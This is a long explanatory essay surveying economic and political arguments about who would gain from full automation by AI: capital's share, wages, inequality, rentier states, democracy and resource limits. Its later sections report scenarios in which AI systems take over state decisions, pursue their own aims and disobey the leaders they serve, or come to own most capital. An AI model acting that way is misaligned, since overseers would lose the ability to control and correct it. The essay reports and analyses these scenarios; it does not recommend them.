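Some things would stay scarce even if land and energy were unlimited. The economist Fred Hirsch wrote about them in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, by Donald Hirsch, quotes his definition of the positional economy, which covers things that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and things that crowding spoils. *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth* (Lee, 2016) gives the examples of a place at Harvard and a holiday home in the Hamptons, a group of fashionable seaside towns near New York.

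Technology can't remove this kind of scarcity. Engineers could build thousands of homes with a sea view, but only one could have the best view. Harvard could admit ten times as many students, but its degree would be less exclusive. *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), by the Israeli think tank Shaharit, takes its title from Hirsch's image for this competition, in which everyone makes an effort and nobody gets ahead. Tim Jackson, in an essay also called *Social Limits to Growth*, writes that Hirsch thought such social limits were more immediate than physical limits.

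Suppose 1,000 households want the ten best houses in a town. If every household becomes ten times richer, the same ten households can still outbid the others, and the price rises about tenfold. If only the owners of AI become richer, the houses go to them. The number of good houses stays the same in both cases, so each household's chance of getting one depends on how rich it is compared with the others. Even a generous basic income would not improve that chance much for people who own no AI.

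Hirsch's critics think he overstated this. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejected what he took to be Hirsch's central claim, that economic growth only inflates the price of positional goods. Lee calls Hirsch's book needlessly gloomy. They are right that much growth has nothing to do with rank. A warm house or an antibiotic is just as useful when everyone else has one. People can also compete in many rankings, so someone who will never be rich can still be the best chess player in the village.

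But Musk's forecast requires people to stop competing for things, and the wish to stand out makes that less likely. Imas builds on the same wish in *What will be scarce?*, where he expects scarcity to move to goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them.

Being outranked also does more harm in some areas than in others. Having a weaker lawyer than one's opponent can mean losing a home or custody of a child, which is worse than the disappointment of missing out on a house in the Hamptons. AI could give both sides of a lawsuit better lawyers than almost anyone can afford today, but the side that can pay for more computing might still have the advantage.

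## The case that the owners would take most of the gains

If land and minerals earn only a small part of income, most of the gains from automation could go to the people who own the machines. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect this to happen unless governments redistribute heavily. They put natural resources at about 5% of world income and think the figure may stay low for a long time. Their conclusion is about shares of output, so someone with a tiny share could still be richer than today.

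### Why more capital has usually helped workers

The essay's title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the 2013 book in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow across generations until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. He wrote that rich people save more than poor people and earn better returns on their savings.

Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because labour and capital have been complements. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated machinery, each machine earned less, while workers, who became scarcer relative to machines, earned more.

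The essay compares capital to water. Suppose a few people own all the oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new oasis earns more, but also lowers the price of water a little. If all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls by more than the quantity rises, so their combined income drops and the benefit goes to everyone who uses water. But robots that could do any job would stay useful however many there were. Their owners could keep adding more without driving down the return, and capital's share of income would approach one.

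The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines which of these happens. The table shows the outcomes if capital starts with a third of income and machinery per worker grows tenfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share of income afterwards | Owners' total income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.2 times the old level | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
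| 2 | 61% | 5.4 times | 1.7 times |

Wages rise in every row, including the one where owners take most of the income. If machinery grew a thousandfold with an elasticity of two, capital's share would reach 94%, but wages would be eleven times their starting level.

Most of the evidence so far puts the elasticity below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Rognlie (2014) argued in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* that economists should also subtract depreciation, the value that machines lose each year. If a machine earns $10 and loses $6 in value, its owner keeps $4. If its earnings fall by 20%, to $8, the owner keeps $2, half as much as before. After this correction, Rognlie found elasticities well below the ones Piketty had assumed.

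Some evidence supports Piketty. Bunker (2014), in *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution*, reported on a paper by the economists Karabarbounis and Neiman that put the elasticity above one even after accounting for depreciation. That result doesn't hold if labour's share fell because of globalisation or institutional changes rather than technology.

None of these studies could observe an economy that does not need workers. Trammell told Patel in June 2026 that nothing has yet been completely automated across its whole supply chain. Even for American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the income along the chain.

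### Who owns capital now

If nearly all income came from capital, income would come to be distributed much like ownership, which is much less equal than income is now. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything. In a country where 10% of people shared all the income equally and the rest had none, it would be 0.9.

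Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth figure is uncertain. They first used 0.83, from a report that the bank UBS later took offline. They estimate well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

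If all income went to owners of capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. According to the essay, it would probably go higher, because poorer families hold much of their wealth as houses, which would contribute little to an automated economy. Even a boom in land prices might not help them much, since land makes up little of a typical house's value. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

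Ordinary investors may also find it harder to buy the assets that gain most. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute the rise mainly to ideas and software becoming more valuable relative to equipment. Outsiders can't easily judge what a secret technology is worth, and publishing the details would reduce its value. Small savers, unlike large investors, can't pay experts to investigate, so they offer less for the shares and the firm has less reason to list on a stock exchange.

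By June 2026 Trammell was less worried about this. He told Patel that private firms made up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that investing across the whole economy would probably keep getting easier. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon. That would help people with savings to invest, but 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

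AI companies may not be the biggest winners. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to people who shipped and bought goods, not railway owners. In the June conversation, Imas contrasted electricity, whose benefits went mostly to its users, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the profit. If AI turned out like electricity, the gains would be spread across companies of every kind, and a fund holding shares in all those companies would capture a good part.

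### Why the gap could keep widening

Trammell and Patel think income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95 if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks to their wealth. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

But people don't save equally, and the difference matters more when returns are high. Take two families with equal fortunes and no other income, one of which saves 90% of its income and the other 60%. At a return of 5% a year, the first family would be about twice as rich as the second after 50 years. At 20%, it would be nearly 14 times as rich. In the past, heavy saving by the rich pushed returns down and wages up, which limited how far the gap could grow. That limit would disappear if robots replaced workers.

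Better returns for the rich would have the same effect as higher saving. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. AI might narrow this gap by giving everyone good advice. Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would close entirely, because some investments would still be open only to large investors.

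Heirs have often used up family fortunes. According to the essay, this is likely to become rarer as the rich use trusts that stop their descendants from spending the capital. A family that did spend everything could no longer earn its fortune back by working.

Imas was sceptical when Patel put this to him. He said that rich industrialists have usually accumulated wealth to be admired, and then built libraries and bought things. If they had all the capital they wanted, returns would fall and they would have less reason to invest. Trammell answered that some people don't tire of accumulating wealth, and that they would end up with most of it because they save the most. A few such people would be enough, but they or their trusts would have to keep saving for a very long time.

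### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' large supply of underused labour. A poor country can quickly make its workers more productive by importing modern equipment and methods, whereas a rich country has to wait for new inventions. Once robots can do the work, an investor has no particular reason to build a factory where workers are plentiful. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

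Natural resources might help a few countries, such as those in the Gulf, where American companies are building data centres because of the oil. But if natural resources earn 5% of world income, the poorest countries would get only 5% of that income even if they owned all of them. Foreigners also own some of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's.

The end of catch-up growth would not by itself make poor countries poorer. If every country's income grew tenfold, everyone would gain even though the ratio between rich and poor stayed the same. Countries that depend on exporting labour-intensive goods face a greater danger, because rich countries could start making those goods at home. Imas told Patel that he could imagine this, but also a future in which freely available AI models let countries such as Nigeria skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did with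 mobile banking. He thought economists had given the question far too little attention.

### Restrepo's model of wages after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached a similar conclusion about shares and a more cheerful one about wages. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. AGI in his model includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

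X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power that goes into the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may not be. As computing power grows, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

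Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now all the computing power in the economy, H is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work, and A is what one unit of computing power produces. A worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work took 1,000 units, and each unit could produce 3 cents' worth of goods elsewhere, the plumber would earn $30 an hour. Supplementary workers would earn less than the cost of automating their jobs, since otherwise firms would automate them.

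Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), where H is the computing capacity of people and Q is that of computers. The share is a half when the two are equal and 1% when computers have 99 times as much. Restrepo puts the world's computers at 10^21 operations per second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion people have about 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. But a good program may need far less computation than a brain to do the same work, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic. Labour's share could therefore collapse long before computers matched brains in raw capacity.

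Restrepo proves that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they produced things in the old way and in the same amounts as before. In a competitive economy, inputs already go to their most productive uses, so moving these workers cannot raise total output. They must therefore already produce, and earn, at least that much outside the zone.

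The proof covers workers as a group, so people whose skills became cheap to replicate could still lose. How suddenly they lost would depend on what was limiting automation. If it was a shortage of computing power, wages would change gradually. If it was a missing algorithm, firms would automate a task as soon as somebody worked out how, and wages would drop at once for people who had no other task to move to.

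### When wages would fall

The no-AI zone works only if its workers don't need anything that AI has made more expensive. In Restrepo's starting economy, people produce everything with labour alone. A simple example shows what happens if workers already depend on machines.

Suppose there are 100 machines for each worker and people have to do half of all tasks. If output is 2√(KL), with K machines and L workers, output per worker is 20. The worker earns 10 and each machine earns its owner 0.1. Now suppose every machine can do any task as well as a person, so that output becomes K + L, or 101. The worker now earns 1, and each machine earns its owner 1. Output has risen fivefold and the wage has fallen by 90%. The worker can't go back to the old method, because it yields 20 and renting the 100 machines would now cost 100. Wages also collapse in Korinek and Suh's model once workers stop being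 scarce relative to machines.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails in a similar way once land is included, because a zone without AI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy. He replies that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise, and that people own those resources "just as we own labor".

Korinek and Suh's formula shows how workers who own no land can lose even when the combined income of workers and landowners rises. If workers and machines each start with 45 units of income and landowners with 10, a tenfold rise in the combined number of workers and machines would raise landowners' income to 79 and cut the original workers' income to 36. The two groups' combined income would double, from 55 to 115, but the many workers without land would lose a fifth of their wages.

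Technological progress could outweigh these losses. In a second version of Restrepo's model, computers also do research. If computing power grows at a rate g, output eventually grows at g(1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. His equations imply that wages grow at g/β. With g at 20% a year and β at 2, output would grow by about 30% a year and wages by 10%. Workers would get richer quickly while their share of income shrank towards zero.

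Trammell and Patel's conclusion is compatible with wages either rising or falling. In January 2026 they added a note saying that wages might be very high even after full automation. A vanishing labour share of income makes ownership matter more, but people who live on their wages become poorer only if those wages fall or buy less.

### Albrecht's objections

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, the economist Albrecht (2026) accepts that easier substitution would raise capital's share but doubts that it would reach 100%. It might stop at 60% or 70%. He argues that the share would keep rising only if machines were perfect substitutes for labour, making labour worthless, or if owners kept adding capital forever.

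Restrepo's model shows that the first of these is a mistake. A worker who is interchangeable with a robot earns what the robot earns. With ten robots for every worker, labour would still receive one eleventh of all income, or about 9%. Labour's share therefore approaches zero only if the number of robots per worker keeps growing.

Albrecht's second condition is more serious. As in Korinek and Suh's model, a machine has to earn enough to cover its depreciation and reward savers for waiting. AI hardware goes out of date quickly, so he suggests it might lose 30% of its value a year. If savers also want 3%, a machine has to earn 33% of its value a year to be worth building, however many machines already exist.

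Owners could take most of the income even if accumulation didn't go on forever. In Korinek and Suh's formula, with a fixed factor that earns 10% of income, machines that earned 28% a year would not be worth building. If they earned 40% at first, the combined number of workers and machines would grow nearly sevenfold before the return fell to 33%, and by then labour's share would have fallen from 45% to about 7%.

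Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's proposal to tax capital. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax and the government takes half, they need 10% before tax, so they build fewer machines. As long as machines make workers more productive, having fewer of them lowers wages, so workers bear much of the tax. The objection is weaker once machines fully replace workers. In the simple economy where output is K + L (capital plus labor), a worker earns 1 however many machines there are, so the tax slows growth without lowering wages. Trammell and Patel accept that it would slow growth. Zvi adds that the government could give the revenue to workers.

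### Whether people would still own the capital

Zvi agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, calling it "basic math", but he doesn't expect humans to remain the main owners. If the law let AI systems own property, the most capable ones would probably save more and invest better than people, so saving and investing would enrich them instead of patient families. If the law forbade AIs from owning property, he thinks they would find it hard to do business.

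Owners can also lose their position without anyone confiscating their property. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that capital mostly meant farmland until the Industrial Revolution changed what counted as capital. Owning farmland did not keep landowners in control of the new economy. Today's shareholders could likewise lose control if AI changes which assets matter most.

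Trammell and Patel say their essay explores what follows if Piketty's model fits an automated economy, and is not a full forecast. If it does fit, their conclusion about labour's share depends mainly on machines being able to replace people throughout the supply chain and remaining worth building. It also requires that people don't spend most of their money on things only humans can provide. In his later essay for Forethought, Trammell concedes that even a mild taste for human performers could keep labour's share high if people tired of everything else, though he expects new inventions to prevent that.

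For today's rich and their heirs to receive the gains, they would have to hold the right assets, keep control of them against both governments and AIs, and go on saving. Those conditions are far less certain than the fall in labour's share, and if they failed, the gains could go to other owners and still not reach people who own nothing.

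## The case that a small group would have little reason to share

People who own nothing would depend on the owners of the machines, or on a government able to tax those owners. Some writers doubt that either would have much reason to help, because states and firms look after ordinary people today largely out of a need for them, which AI could end.

### Why states and firms invest in people

Drago and Laine (2025) give a detailed version of the argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power, by voting or rebelling. A government funded by taxes collects more when its citizens earn more, so it pays for schools, roads and reliable courts. A technology company gives its engineers free meals and does their laundry because otherwise a rival might hire them.

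*The benevolence of the butcher*, an earlier essay, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. It argues that industrial wealth spread because factory owners needed literate workers and people to buy their goods.

If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work more cheaply than people, firms would stop hiring, and income tax would disappear along with wages. The government would depend on taxes from AI companies, so educating a child would no longer bring in any revenue. Strikes would achieve nothing, because nobody would want the strikers' labour. If robots also replaced soldiers and police, no human would be there to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. People might keep the vote, but only while whoever commanded the robots accepted the results.

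Drago and Laine expect two objections. One is that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. They reply that parents may well want human teachers, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools. The other objection is that companies need customers. *The benevolence of the butcher* describes a hypothetical economy whose only customers are the 10,000 people who own all the machines. They trade with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves.

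*The Intelligence Curse* adds that a state that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals. How far it fell behind would depend on the size of the tax. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One reinvests everything it produces and grows by 30% a year, while the other gives 1% of its output to its people and grows by 29.7%. After 50 years, the second country's economy would be about 11% smaller. If it gave away 10% and grew by 27%, its economy would be 69% smaller. A country in a long race for military power might therefore refuse to give generously, but the race alone would hardly stop it from keeping people alive.

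### Why elites extended the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed an influential theory of why rich elites agreed to democracy. As Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain it in *Liberalism Forever*, the elites faced a threat of revolution that came and went, and they couldn't credibly promise to keep sharing once it passed.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the poor get 20. A revolution would permanently destroy 30% of output. If it succeeded, the poor would take the remaining 70, and if it failed, they would get nothing. In a crisis, when a revolution has a 60% chance of success, it is worth 42 a year to them on average. The rich could offer them 42, but the poor expect them to go back to paying 20 in calmer times, when the chance of success might be only 10% and a revolution would be worth only 7. So the poor reject the offer and revolt. If the rich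 give them the vote instead, the majority sets taxes in calm years as well as in crises, and the rich would need something like a coup to reverse it.

Robot soldiers might cut a revolution's chance of success to 1%, even in a crisis. A revolution would then be worth 0.7 a year, and the rich could let the income of the poor fall almost to nothing before it made sense for the poor to rebel.

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) applied this theory to automation. Industry had made democracy less frightening to the rich, because voters can divide up a landed estate much more easily than a car factory, and a manufacturer can threaten to build the next factory abroad. The schools that voters wanted also supplied industry with useful workers. Full automation would reverse much of this. A large class living on welfare might demand radical redistribution, so democracy would threaten the rich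 more, and ending it would be less risky for them. Dictatorship was normal for most of the 5,000 years since states appeared. Garfinkel thinks a major decline in democracy is more likely than not, though he warns that theories of why democracy spread are very hard to confirm.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Von Knebel (2026) reviews several explanations in *Tearing at the Seams* and doubts that fear of revolt was the main one. Countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi. Defenders of the theory reply that rebels don't need to be capable of winning, as long as defeating them would be expensive.

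Von Knebel finds better support for the idea that governments extended the vote to raise mass armies, since most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars. The need for educated workers may also have mattered, but schooling takes decades to produce benefits and these spread widely, so a single factory owner had little reason to give up power for it. Automation would weaken all these motives, so the argument about AI doesn't depend on which one mattered most. But the argument would be wrong if people won the vote mainly because of ideas about justice, or if voting has since become a habit that no longer depends on the conditions that produced it.

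### Evidence from oil and mineral states

No country has yet stopped needing its people, but some governments rely largely on revenue from oil or minerals instead of taxes. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy observed that such a government depends less on its citizens and has more money to bribe or suppress opponents. The "resource curse", a term the economist Richard Auty coined in 1993, is the broader claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse in the long run. Paul Krugman calls it "familiar though controversial".

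*The Intelligence Curse* borrows a comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers care first about staying in power, and build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This fits the bargaining-power theory well, and it suggests that rulers would have little reason to provide for people who could no longer threaten them.

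The results of comparisons across many countries are less clear, partly because researchers measure resource wealth in different ways. Some measure dependence, which is the share of a country's economy, exports or government revenue that comes from resources. Others measure abundance, which is the amount a country produces or owns per person. If two countries each mine $1,000 worth of copper per person, their copper abundance is the same. But if one has an income of $50,000 per person and the other $2,000, copper makes up 2% of the first economy and 50% of the second. A country can therefore look dependent just because it has few other industries, in which case mining may not be what made it poor.

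Viguié (2026), in *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials*, compared the two measures using 50 years of data on 30 minerals. Neither had a robust effect on economic growth, and the apparent harm from dependence came largely from the measurement problem. Viguié also cites two reviews of earlier studies, one that found a "negligible" average effect on growth and one that found a "soft" curse, mainly in developing countries. Fosu and Gafa (2023), in *The Future of Natural Resources and Development*, are more pessimistic and describe the evidence of a curse in low- and middle-income countries as widespread. They measure dependence, and report that resources supply on average 32% of government revenue in the Middle East and North Africa and about 21% in sub-Saharan Africa.

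Studies of growth don't test their argument very well, though, because Drago and Laine accept that an automated economy would produce far more but doubt that ordinary people would get any of it. Resources can also slow growth for reasons unrelated to whether rulers need their people. For example, an oil boom can push up a country's currency and make its other exports too expensive to sell.

Research on oil and democracy comes closer to the question. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner agree that most published studies find that oil harms democracy, but some of these studies find that it makes countries less democratic and others that it helps existing dictatorships last. The results also depend on the region and the period. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic and Middle Eastern ones have stayed autocratic, while in Africa and Southeast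 Asia some have become democratic and others have not. Smith and Waldner conclude that any political curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they no longer find it after correcting for survivorship bias, the error of looking only at cases that lasted. Elsewhere, oil may sometimes have helped new democracies survive.

The institutions a country had before the money arrived seem to matter a good deal. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an active press. Fosu and Gafa credit strong institutions for Botswana's sustained economic success, which Nigeria has not matched.

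The share of revenue that comes from resources explains much less. Drago and Laine put it at about 30% in Norway and about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This weakens the claim that rulers neglect people whenever they have another source of money. But Norway's government raises about 70% of its revenue elsewhere, and it needs Norwegians to run the country. Its success is therefore an encouraging sign for a democracy that comes to need its people less, but weaker evidence about one that no longer needs them at all.

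### Where AI differs from oil

Some differences between AI and oil make the argument stronger. Oil states need workers to extract the oil, soldiers to guard it and officials to spend the money. They also need foreign buyers, who can buy elsewhere. A country with enough robots, energy and raw materials could do without most of these people. Oil also runs out or loses its value, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine note that Saudi Arabia has tried to reform its treatment of women while moving away from oil. They see no such pressure on a state that relies on AI, because AI doesn't run out and keeps improving.

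Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil fails for a different reason. The theory of the rentier state, as the economist Hazem Beblawi set it out, applies to governments that live mainly on money from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. Gulf states also own their oil, so they don't have to tax anyone to get the money. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would have to tax those citizens, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production. Redistribution would also help people buy shares in AI, so the government would come to depend on more people.

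This reply works well if millions of people own AI systems. If a few companies own them, the government needs those companies' cooperation but can still ignore everyone else. Goldstein and Salib answer that voters could then force the government to expropriate or heavily regulate the owners, who would have very few votes. That answer assumes that elections still decide who governs, which is the point in dispute.

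### Replies based on custom, law and disruption

Rich countries already support many people whose labour is in little demand. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, give the old, the disabled and the destitute as examples, and argue that nothing prevents such support from continuing indefinitely. They compare it with paying taxes. If one rich citizen evades tax, the others' taxes fund the courts that force that citizen to pay. Each has a reason to keep contributing, because the rest would punish anyone who stopped.

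But most pensioners used to work, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old too. People who have never been able to work are a better example, although they are a small minority and most of them have relatives who work and vote. Trammell and Ho's reply also assumes that no owner or group of owners can defeat the courts and their supporters. If one company or general controlled most of the robot soldiers, the others could not punish a refusal to pay. Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a stronger guarantee.

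The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objects that capital alone does not control law and democracy. Rich people in many countries pay taxes they dislike and lose cases in court, even though they could buy more weapons than the judge could. This is a good reason not to assume that whoever owns the AI will rule, but it holds only if the army and police obey the government and the government obeys the law. A state with loyal robots could make the richest company pay its taxes, but it might also be able to ignore voters. Krier helped describe this danger in work he co-wrote on an AI-powered "Despotic Leviathan", which Drago and Laine cite.

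Trammell and Patel argue that people who aren't needed for production can still have power if they are able to disrupt it. AI might make weapons such as engineered viruses easier to build, and a worker who threatened to release one could in principle demand $100,000 a year. They don't recommend this, but they hope societies could deliberately give people a milder form of this power, enough to win them a say in how laws are made. They compare this to going to the gym, which people took up when their jobs no longer kept them fit.

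Their reply works only if many people have the means to use force and the controllers can't find and disarm them. Drago and Laine expect instead that AI surveillance will spot nearly every serious threat and that cheap drones will defeat armed uprisings. Goldstein and Salib think either outcome is possible, since the same technology may help both the police and the rebels. Even if the rebels gained more, a virus that could frighten a dictator could also kill millions of innocent people.

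Trammell and Patel also think that redistribution would be easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep large incomes, and voters tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. But if voters could take most of the owners' wealth without doing much harm to the economy, the owners would have a strong reason to weaken democracy first. The outcome would therefore depend largely on whether elected governments controlled the robot armies before anyone else did.

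### What the controllers might want

Even if the controllers had no need to share, they might not want to keep everything. They might lose very little by sharing, so whether they did could depend on their motives. Someone who wants comfort can only use so many houses, meals and servants. Such a person would find owning half a planet almost as pleasant as owning a whole one, and might give the rest away out of mild kindness or to be admired.

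Other aims have no such limit. A ruler who wants to be the richest person alive has a reason not to give away anything that would help a rival catch up. One who wants to conquer other countries or settle other planets can use every spare tonne of metal to build more ships. *The Intelligence Curse* mentions colonising Mars and excavating the oceans as possible projects, and adds that even people who only want pleasure will want to protect their position, which could take vast resources. A frightened ruler might pay people to stay quiet, or might decide it was safer to watch and disarm them.

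In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026), the inequality economist Branko Milanovic writes that money is only one of the motives of the founders of today's AI companies. He writes that they are also searching for utopia, want to spread humanity beyond the Earth and are ready to use political power to get the society they want. In his view, Silicon Valley's tycoons would like to remove many decisions from popular control. Someone with such plans might be generous to people who fitted into them and impatient with those who got in the way. But the founders differ from one another, and they may not be in charge by the time AI can do all work.

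A ruler also has to satisfy supporters, whatever the ruler personally wants. Goldstein and Salib use a political science model of this, called selectorate theory, to explain why democracies provide public goods such as roads and schools. Suppose a ruler can either divide 1,000 in cash among supporters or spend it on a road worth 5 to every citizen. With 10 supporters, each would get 100, so they prefer the cash. With 1,000 supporters, each would get only 1, so they prefer the road, which everyone else can then use too.

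Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this should change in a future democracy. But if democracy failed, the model suggests that a dictator with obedient machines might need almost no supporters, whereas dictators today need generals, police chiefs and tax collectors, who can change sides. Such a dictator would have more left over to give the public but less reason to give it. Rivals with separate armies of machines might compete for public support, though it isn't clear what the public could offer them if machines did both the work and the fighting.

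### How the owners could lose control

The people who control advanced AI may not keep that control. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the programmer Fernando Borretti argues that shares in AI companies will not protect even billionaires. Once machines run the economy and the state has the weapons, he sees the owners as an unnecessary layer between the two. Their wealth is then only a legal claim, which lasts as long as the state respects it.

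Borretti expects the state to stop respecting private ownership in a serious war. In his scenario, the government demands the factories, and when the owners sue, it arrests them and takes their shares. States that seize property usually suffer for it today, because people work and invest less when they expect to be robbed. But obedient machines would go straight back to work for the new owner. The public would be unlikely to defend the billionaires, who would have no army of their own.

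Next, the government's human leaders lose control. They need sleep, understand less than the AI systems that advise them and take longer to decide. A state that lets AI direct its defence can respond to an attack faster than a rival that waits for its president, so countries at war hand over more and more decisions to AI. Eventually the leaders only choose from options that the AI systems have written, and the systems can predict their choices. This can happen without anyone planning it, because states that keep people in charge would be more likely to lose.

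The first part of the argument, the seizure of property, depends on AI that obeys the government and a government willing to break or rewrite the law. The second part depends on rivalry so intense that leaders give up control even though they can see where that leads. Rival governments might agree to keep people in charge of some decisions, as they have agreed to limit some weapons, although each would worry that the others were cheating. A country might also accept slower decisions if a machine's mistake could start a nuclear war. Borretti admits that people and AI working together might be more productive than AI alone, which would give the state a reason to keep people involved, but he hasn't seen a convincing case for it.

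Goldstein and Salib raise the possibility that AI systems would have their own aims and come into conflict with the leaders they serve. If the systems were poor, they might even want the same taxes and benefits as poor people. Non-owners would then have an unexpected ally, but only if the systems could refuse a dictator's orders. That ability would also let them disobey a parliament.

Borretti thinks people might not be poor in such a world. He expects that the government would at first tax the machines and pay out welfare, which people would spend on food and rent. Even after the machines had taken over, people might live as comfortably as pets. But neither they nor the former owners would have any way to make the machines keep providing for them.

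## Whether land, energy and materials would hold output back

Owners and rulers can only share what their machines produce, and machines need metal, electricity and land. Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that these are limited, but they disagree about how soon the limits would slow an automated economy and how far inventors could find replacements for whatever ran short. Optimists point out that mines and farms have kept up with demand for more than two centuries, while pessimists reply that no economy has ever been a hundred times the size of today's.

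### What natural resources earn now

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, put natural resources' share of the world's income at less than 5% and found no trend in it over the past half century, although the world's population doubled in that time. If resources had been holding the economy back, their owners should have been able to demand a larger share.

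The figure covers fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. It leaves out urban land, so it does not include the rent on a plot in central London. It also leaves out things nobody pays for, such as the atmosphere's capacity to absorb smoke.

The share can also rise for years at a time. Dávila, Fernández and Zuleta (2021), in *The Natural Resource Boom and the Uneven Fall of the Labor Share*, found that it grew by 11.8% across 47 countries between 1995 and 2010, when China's demand pushed up commodity prices. That would raise a 5% share to about 5.6%. Even so, they estimate that the boom explains about a quarter of the fall in labour's share of income during the 2000s.

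Eden and Kuruc apply their result only to populations close to those of the past. An economy a hundred times larger than today's would be far outside that range. A resource's low share of income today is weak evidence about such an economy, because the share reflects what a little more of the resource is worth now. Suppose every robot needs a kilogram of some metal, and the world's mines can never supply more than 1,000 tonnes a year. While manufacturers build 100,000 robots a year, they need only 100 tonnes, so mine owners compete for customers and the metal sells for little more than it costs to dig up. Once manufacturers want to build more than a million robots a year, there isn't enough metal, and mine owners can charge almost everything a robot is worth beyond its other costs. The metal's share of income would stay close to zero through a tenfold expansion and then jump.

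That example makes the extreme assumption that the resource has no substitutes. But in the earlier calculation, with an elasticity of one half, a resource's share of income also rose from 5% to 84%. The steady share of the past 50 years could mean that firms replace resources easily, or that replacing them is difficult but supply and efficiency have grown about as fast as everything else. In the second case, the share would rise if AI multiplied machines faster than it improved mines and solar panels.

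### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to use up the planet's resources, accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon. Simon let Ehrlich choose the raw materials, and he picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put $200 on each. If the metals cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon.

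All five metals in the Simon-Ehrlich bet became cheaper, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by about 20%, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly.

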